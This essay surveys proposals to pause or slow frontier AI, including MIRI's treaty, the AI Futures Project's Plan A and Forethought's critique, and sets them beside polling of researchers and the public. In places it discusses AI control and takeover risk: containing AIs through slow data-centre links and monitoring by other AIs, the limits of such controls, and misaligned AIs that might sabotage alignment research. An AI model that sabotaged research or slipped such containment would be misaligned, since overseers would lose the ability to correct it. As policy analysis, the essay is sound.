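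The treaty would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the limits last. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

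Countries would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then with whatever other means they had of disrupting the project. Carlsmith thinks such an agreement may need the threat of cyber or military attack behind it, which risks war between great powers.

Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon. The treaty depends on stopping before anyone trains an AI that can largely automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be much more intrusive. METR has since tentatively attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Full automation may still be some way off, but the treaty might already need some of the controls its drafters hoped to avoid.

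### Why decades, and what to do with them

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They still want a treaty that could last much longer, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments could always end it early. Their suggested conditions for ending the pause include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment and other effects of AI.

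Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date because they regard superintelligence built with present knowledge as almost certain doom. If they are right, a fixed term would only postpone the disaster unless researchers learned to build superintelligence safely before the term ended. Carlsmith reports that they want to use the delay to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's geniuses could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the technique, create people with enhanced minds, and then wait for those people to do the research. He adds that enhanced people might seek power, as a misaligned AI might.

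Smarter people might also build superintelligence sooner, as an *AI 2040* author pointed out in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. A commenter had proposed raising the whole population's intelligence, which the author thought almost impossible within 30 years. The author still took a longer ban seriously and said that the one included in *AI 2040*, "Plan S", might even be better than the main plan.

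Carlsmith would rather have AI do most of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this an irresponsible gamble, because the first AGIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly and misaligned ones might not try. This disagreement largely explains how long a delay each side favours. A few years might be enough if AI can safely do the research, but even decades might not be enough if people have to do it themselves.

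### Plan A

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres where each country could inspect the other's work. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

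In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade, they pause with AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts and put huge numbers of copies of these AIs to work on alignment. People do not have to trust the AIs, because the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Alexander says such controls would not hold a superintelligence.

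Life would still change very quickly. In some years the economy would more than double, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than this. Agreements between rivals break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did within a few years. A country that secretly kept the missing 1.5% of chips might build superintelligence in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university laboratory could train a dangerous model, and no treaty could monitor every laboratory. MIRI's treaty has all of these problems too, though its research ban is meant to delay the last one.

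Plan A allows research into algorithms but requires companies to publish what they find, and regulators decide which methods are too dangerous to use. A commenter on the announcement objected that publication would spread the ideas most likely to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The *AI 2040* author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check companies' safety claims.

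### If the agreement collapsed

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, argues that Plan A could make a collapse much more dangerous. Software progress would pause while companies kept adding chips, creating a compute overhang. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes uncontrolled AI development about five times as fast. Development that would have taken a year at the start would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

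The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other would attack.

Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out this threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would protect the cheating country, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return. To prevent rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. If the attacker's government took a few days to decide, it might act too late.

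Forethought leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips while letting software improve slowly. Under this plan, secret projects could copy new software more easily than they could obtain chips, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people cannot read. But governments could allow more chips at any time, whereas they would be very reluctant to demolish data centres they had already allowed and people had come to depend on. *AI 2040* considered a similar plan competitive with Plan A, and the commenter who suggested it thought it could gain 15 to 30 years.

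### Slowing American companies first

A treaty with China could take years to negotiate. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), written in about a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, the group suggests four ways for the US government to start alone:

1. Stop frontier capability work temporarily, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
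2. Require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for building stronger models.
3. Let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the existential risk each company may create, at perhaps 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group sees the stop as a temporary measure. It would then choose either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, and move to the risk cap once competent assessors were available.

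Under the second option, companies have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would have to publish its discoveries, and rivals could copy them. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and allow some exceptions to the publication rule.

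The nine-month rule would delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. It would also give the public access to a model before the company used it to build the next one. It would slow progress less than the compute shares at first, and more later. The group wants most of the extra time to come late, when the danger is greatest and AIs can help with safety research. It thinks a well-run risk cap would achieve this better than either rule.

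The group illustrates the risk cap with figures that Gan borrowed for his model, in which the cap lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The United States would stay ahead of China throughout. If three companies each create an average risk of 1% a month, the total reaches 40% after 17 months. If the slower pace stretched development from 18 months to 30, the same monthly average would allow a total of about 60%, and each company's average would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

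The group calls even 1% a month enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month works out to about 14,000 times that risk per hour. The cap would also depend on the assessors' judgment, so companies would press them for favourable estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are a cruder tool but harder to manipulate.

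Under IFP's plan, a slowdown would begin only if dangerous kinds of automated research passed a set threshold. People who disagree about how soon AI will automate research could support the same rule, because sceptics would expect it never to apply. IFP also proposes 23 preparatory measures, including at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. These measures would be useful even if the danger never came. The plan's weak point is that a crossing of the threshold could go unnoticed. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed one of its own thresholds without recognising it.

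### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways a pause could come about.

| Kind of pause | What limits its length | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer pauses alone | A rival catches up | It may be too short to help |
| One government orders a moratorium | Politics and foreign competition | Useless bureaucracy, a military exemption, lasting too long |
| Countries agree on a ban | Cheating and countries that refuse to join | A permanent ban, global tyranny, or secret work if enforcement is weak |

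He finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself, but he puts current leads at only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when they came close to building dangerous systems, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centres were idle. This pause would fit Bostrom's preference for a short, late one, but would give MIRI almost none of the time it wants.

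### Secret and military work

A ban could drive AI work underground or into countries that refuse to cooperate. An exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where Bostrom expects less public oversight, more destructive uses and perhaps less competent alignment research. MIRI's proposed treaty would bind governments as well as companies, but inspectors would need access to military sites, and talks on Soviet biological weapons broke down over that kind of access.

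Carlsmith thinks controls on compute could prevent anyone from building a world-ending AI for at least a few years. He doubts they could last for decades, because algorithm research doesn't need buildings that are easy to spot. Making sure that nobody was doing it anywhere would require surveillance that would be frightening in itself.

Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of qualified researchers, and the AI Futures Project on the small number of hidden chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, though, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips could do as much after four years as the entire stock could do at the start. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if secret research goes much more slowly, or if superintelligence needs far more than the original stock could provide. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who suspected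 a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Carlsmith thinks a regulator within one country can approve AI systems without controlling them, just as aviation officials certify aircraft without building any. This kind of approval is much harder between rival countries. An international body might need to study an American system's most secret methods to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would assume that any Chinese staff would pass those methods to China. Countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything or by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose rules on the rest. The last two options would concentrate power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint.

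Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards. But they argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and obey its owners, since people could resist an abusive inspectorate far more easily than a ruler with a superintelligence. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because people would then face the risk of government abuse long before the inspectorate prevented any danger.

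A deal could also shift power between countries. Under Plan A, China's share of the world's compute would rise from 8% to 20% by 2040, while the American share would fall from 80% to 35%. China would have access to everyone's published algorithms. If the deal collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race, and Forethought fears that this would lead to a single global dictator. Forethought still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover more than it raises the risk of a dictatorship.

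Plan A's solution to coups and broken agreements is to give AIs final control of nuclear weapons around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Alexander says human governments would continue to make ordinary policy. If people were wrong about the AIs' alignment, the mistake could then be impossible to correct.

### A pause that never ends

A temporary pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each generation of leaders might also be fairly young and healthy, and so have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent indefinite delay in most cases, but it might not if a single power or an international body controlled the launch.

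The danger that a pause becomes permanent matters on both moral views, because people alive today would lose the chance of much longer lives and humanity might lose most of its potential. If a pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%, and a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction, then pausing would be worthwhile only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent were below 11%. If a world without superintelligence were half as good as one with it, the limit would be 25%.

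Carlsmith thinks giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, though he doubts any ban could hold that long. He wants rules for approving further progress as well as for stopping it. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and regulators would keep weighing the remaining danger against the downsides of waiting, including the chance that illegal projects were catching up. He warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because background risk would accumulate while the world waited for it.

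MIRI's conditions for lifting the treaty are open to this objection. If ending the halt requires agreement that alignment methods work, a minority of experts or one reluctant government might be able to prolong it indefinitely. An expiry date would force governments to decide again whether to continue the halt, and Carlsmith mentions such clauses as a way to stop institutions from becoming entrenched. But the treaty might then expire before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

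### Pausing too early

If governments paused AI development before researchers could make good use of the time, people might conclude that pauses were pointless and refuse the next one. Bostrom adds that warnings can lose credibility when nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows. A campaign for a pause could also polarise opinion, or lead AI companies to unite in their own defence and sideline their safety researchers.

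Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments have to stop early or risk stopping too late. The AI Futures Project expects early, moderate limits to make later ones easier, because officials would gain experience and set a precedent. The group wants strict limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether strict limits would do good now, but all favour trying moderate ones immediately.

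OpenAI's experience supports the group a little, since the company ordered a second pause about a month after announcing its first. But both pauses followed real security failures. A government that paused as a precaution, without such a failure, would probably find it harder to pause again.

### Lost investment

Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession and general pessimism, which could lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Alexander has a similar worry about stopping technology, and he supports Plan A partly because he expects it to bring rapid growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider racing towards superintelligence more dangerous.

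The AI Futures Project's compute shares would reduce the financial losses from a delay by letting companies earn money from existing models. Investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of much stronger models could still lose a lot of money, and companies would probably order fewer chips. That would reduce the overhang, which advocates of a long delay should welcome. But it would also slow safety research, because the 25% reserved for it is a share of whatever compute the companies still have.

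## What researchers and the public say about the pace

A delay lasting years would require AI researchers to change their work and voters to accept the drawbacks. Surveys can measure whether both groups are willing, and how much informed people disagree about the danger. Respondents don't know whether waiting would lower the risk, so surveys can't settle that question.

### What AI researchers prefer

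In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They emailed about 18,500 working addresses in October 2023, offering most recipients $50, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI risk. A journal published the study in October 2025, but the answers are from 2023.

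One question asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% of researchers wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster, even though they were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the fear of losing to a less careful rival. The question did not mention a pause or a ban, so the answers are weak evidence about support for either.

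The 27% who chose "current speed" in 2023 were choosing that year's pace, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. If they still want the 2023 pace, they might now join those who want a slowdown, bringing the total to 62%. But they may have grown used to faster progress, or come to like it.

Some researchers have become more outspoken since 2023. More than 1,300 AI workers signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026. In September, Common Dreams quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. These people chose to speak out, so their statements can't show how opinion has shifted among researchers as a whole.

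### How likely researchers think extinction is

Grace and colleagues asked three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each respondent saw only one.

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
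| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers are inconsistent, because respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

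About 68% of researchers surveyed thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, although their forecast for when such AI would arrive moved from 2060 to 2047.

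People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. In 2023, researchers collectively estimated that it would take 27 years for there to be an even chance that AI could solve a famous mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, within about three years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked.

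Even if people agreed on the size of the risk, they could still disagree about when to launch superintelligence, because that also depends on whose lives count and how fast safety research progresses. Researchers agreed more about safety work, with about 70% wanting society to give it higher priority. Governments and companies could do that with or without a delay.

### Whether Americans think AI is moving too fast

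The public is much less divided than the researchers were. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The centre interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. In the poll, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

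Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same main figure, 63%, from a February survey. But only 2% said progress was too slow, and 16% were not sure. Some people who choose "about right" or "too slowly" when pressed may have no firm opinion.

Concern seems to have grown since 2023, when 49% of respondents in the AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast, though differences between the surveys could explain part of the increase. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down. Asking people whether they want a slowdown may therefore draw more agreement than asking whether progress is too fast.

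People can think AI is moving too fast without worrying about superintelligence. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents feared they or someone in their household would lose a job to AI. A pause in frontier development would not fully address that fear, since employers could keep replacing workers with existing models.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents are therefore closer to Nielsen, who worries chiefly about what people would do with superintelligence, than to MIRI.

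### Slower, paused or banned

Support for a halt falls when people can choose a slowdown instead. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular answer, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

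Support for stopping is higher when the question is about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The question combined the pause and the ban, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted both.

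The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Roussel et al., 2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that policy, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64% figure, but that poll asked whether AI could threaten civilisation, and 61% said it could (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). People can believe this without wanting a ban. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought an extremely bad outcome was possible and still wanted faster progress.

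The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about question wording. The June survey offered 1,007 likely voters different pairs of policies. One of the policies was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
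| Mandatory safety standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. A campaigner could truthfully report either figure. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than AP-NORC's, but sampling problems are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap within one survey.

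In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. People tend to agree with statements read to them, which probably inflates this figure. Still, many who rejected the ban must have agreed with this statement. Their answers may have been consistent, because the ban would have covered anything stronger than today's models, while the statement concerned only AI smarter than humans. The standards option also required safeguards to stop AI from evading human control. If no company could build such safeguards, strictly enforced standards would stop development just as a ban would.

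Most polls don't mention a trade-off for going slower. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards did, and 86% supported independent standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But respondents could choose this and still assume that the United States would keep its lead. A stronger test would be to ask whether they would still favor slowing down if China did not.

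Voters also distrust the people who would manage a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for any plan that relies on those companies pausing voluntarily. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

Majority support for going slower still matters to whether a launch would be legitimate. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for strong public support. These polls suggest neither condition has been met in the United States, but they leave out the 96% of humanity who live elsewhere, including in China.

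### Whether people want much longer lives

Bostrom's case for speed depends on people wanting the extra centuries that superintelligence might give them, but many say they don't. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew reported that 56% of American adults said they would refuse treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% said they would accept. Yet 68% thought most other people would accept.

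That question did not promise good health, and people who refuse a hypothetical treatment at 40 may change their minds as death gets closer and gladly take a real one at 85. The patients aged 80 and over in the hospital study that Bostrom cites still valued their time highly.

In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait before launching superintelligence is longer for people who want fewer extra years of life. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years when success brings another 1,400 years of life. For a 30-year-old who hopes to reach 120, and so looks forward to 90 years after a successful launch, it is almost 15 years. Someone who wanted no extra years would have no reason in this model to accept any risk.

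Older people are also warier of AI than Bostrom's model would suggest. He argues that they should generally want an earlier launch because they have less time left. But the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In a poll by YouGov (2026), 18% of Americans aged 45 and over thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 28% of younger adults. Older people may doubt that AI will lengthen their lives, care more about their grandchildren's future than the model assumes, or be less familiar with the technology.

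Doubts about AI in medicine go beyond life extension. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI had proved more accurate. Patients who insist on this might be slow to accept treatments designed by a superintelligence, and an early launch would then save fewer lives.

### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

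Americans are using AI more even as most of them say it is advancing too quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who used it every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Three months later, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, so at least a quarter of adults probably hold this view and use AI themselves. Gallup (2026) notes that Generation Z young adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

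Using AI while supporting a slowdown is not necessarily hypocritical. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still not want its makers to build a superintelligence, and a limit on frontier development could leave existing models in use. Workers may also use AI because their employers or competitors do. One person who stopped would lose the benefit without noticeably slowing the industry, just as a company that pauses alone may only fall behind.

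But customers help pay for the next model regardless of what they tell pollsters. Astra drew heavy demand even though OpenAI had rated its hacking abilities as critical. A government that limited frontier models could expect broad approval at first but might lose some of it once people saw the new products they were missing.
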